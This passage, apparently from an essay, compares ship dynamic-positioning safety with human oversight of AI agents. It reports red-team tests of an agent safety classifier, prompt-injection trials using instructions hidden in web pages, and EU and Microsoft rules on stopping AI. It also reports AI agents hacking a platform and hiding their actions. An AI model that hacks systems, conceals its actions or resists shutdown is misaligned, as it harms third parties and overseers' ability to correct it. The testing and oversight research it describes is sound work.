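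The evidence that people actually lose skills when they use AI is no better than the evidence from ships. The programmers in Yao's study were still learning, and the two colonoscopy studies reached different results.

### Classes, trials and shared incident reports

The IMO's equipment classes give a DP crew a rough idea of what a single fault can do to their vessel. AI agents appear to have no equivalent. Permission modes determine how often an agent asks for approval, and the EU's AI Act groups systems mainly by their use. A classification modelled on DP would group agents by the worst result that one wrong action could have. An agent in the lowest class could change only files that the user can restore. An agent in the highest class might be able to move money or alter live systems, but would need an independent check first.

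Companies do run trials of agents. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety startup, attack auto mode's classifier, then strengthened it and had Apollo test it again. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An update can therefore introduce new failures, so it makes sense to repeat the whole trial after each one.

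Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in material such as web pages could hijack an agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 independent tests than to 720, and the success rate in new scenarios could still be as high as about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also designed the attacks to work against an older model.

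Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes RAMPART, a tool that turns the findings of such attacks into repeatable tests. These trials examine the agent and its safeguards but, like most DP trials, leave out the person who may have to take over.

Shared incident reporting is less developed for AI agents than for ships. Anthropic keeps an internal log and publishes selected cases. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, so it will leave out most near misses. A confidential scheme like IMCA's would have plenty of material. At Gusto, a payroll software company, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, according to Anthropic. Companies could report the blocks that prevented serious harm along with the number of sessions, which would provide the denominator that IMCA's figures lack.

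### Does requiring human oversight work?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in use, according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The person overseeing a system must be able to override or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article.

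Meeting that last condition takes more than a stop button. On the Bibby Topaz, the state the designers had chosen as failsafe was dangerous for the divers. An agent's developer would similarly have to decide where the agent can stop safely, and whether it should finish or reverse a database change before stopping.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the AI Act to delay it. High-risk systems listed by use in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery. An agent that screens job applicants would normally fall under Annex III, but an ordinary coding agent probably falls under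 neither annex.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that this kind of rule assumes, without examining whether it is true, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) raises a similar doubt about recent US policy.

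Anthropic's experiment supports Green's criticism for one form of oversight, in which a person approves every command. It provides much less evidence about oversight in which a person sets limits beforehand or reviews a plan, so it isn't a reason to give up on oversight altogether.

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight but design agents and jobs around what people can do. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI weakens the attention and judgement that the task requires. They respond to three objections:

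- People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.
- Better explanations and logs may solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but point out that explanations can increase misplaced trust and do nothing about fatigue.
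- Better-aligned AI may make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that current laws and safety frameworks still depend on oversight.

The evidence on adaptation is limited. Anthropic's testers became less vigilant within a session, but this does not show how they would behave after months of experience. In Dissanayake and colleagues' small study, people who often delegated to agents were no better at finding hidden mistakes, which partly supports Mitchell and colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues' claim about lasting damage is less well supported. It relies partly on users' own reports and on a study of brain activity during essay writing, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear loss among experienced doctors.

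Microsoft's approach focuses on ensuring that people can stop an AI system. Its draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, would require the company's models never to resist correction or shutdown, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). A model that broke the code would have to count the task as a failure. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that agents would not be allowed to expand their own goals, and that any sub-agents they delegated to would also have to obey a shutdown.

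A dependable stop for AI agents addresses a danger that DP designers did not have to consider, which is that agents may try to hide what they have done. A DP system in the wrong mode may counteract its operator's commands, but it doesn't conceal its actions. About 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters after the incident that the matter was urgent.

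A dependable stop doesn't help a supervisor who hasn't noticed anything wrong. In the time-budget example, it secures the last 5 of the 85 seconds. The draft's requirement that models keep their reasoning visible could shorten the other 80, if the reasoning is accurate. When Microsoft published the draft, it was not yet training models on it and planned to use a revised version from 2027, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026).

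### Designing agents for takeover

The DP cases and the studies of agents suggest several specific measures. Few of them have had a test with people supervising agents:

| Measure | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|
| Check irreversible actions automatically before they run | Blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands |
| Ask a person to approve every command | Stopped 13.6% of the same commands |
| Link each requirement of the task to evidence | Slightly better judgments in a small test, but no more wrong answers found |
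| Stop an agent and all its sub-agents with one command, then diagnose | No takeover test |
| On a change of mode, list what the agent can now do without a check | No test |
| Provide a handover note when the agent stops | No test |
| Have supervisors regularly do the work without an agent | No test with agents |

The evidence is strongest for the automated check. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant approvals, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that oversight can be burdensome and can defeat the purpose of using an agent. Requiring a person's approval only for irreversible actions would reduce that burden. In the example, the supervisor would have to review 1 action in 100.

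A handover note should list unfinished operations, programs still running, failed steps and other agents working on the same task. The software should compile it from the record of commands, because the agent's own summary could repeat the agent's mistake. In a survey by Wróbel and colleagues, more ship masters found the officer's handover effective than found the bridge alarms effective, which suggests that such a note could help.

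Mitchell and colleagues also propose "canaries", known errors that an employer plants in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. A missed canary could trigger a break or retraining. Anthropic's results suggest that this would work badly for individuals, because even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands, so one miss is weak evidence that a person is tired. At the testers' rates, however, a team would catch about 17 of 100 canaries when fresh and 5 when tired, a difference large enough to show whether shorter shifts help.

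Other proposals concern how employers organise the work, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls an overlooked part of oversight. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating supervisors, giving them breaks and removing output targets that discourage careful review. They also want an agent's work to be approved by someone who doesn't benefit from the approval, which would rule out most developers who supervise their own agents.

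Researchers could test many of these measures more easily than their equivalents at sea. They could replay the same agent failure to hundreds of people in a copy of a real system, give half of them a handover note or a single stop command, and count the irreversible actions that follow.
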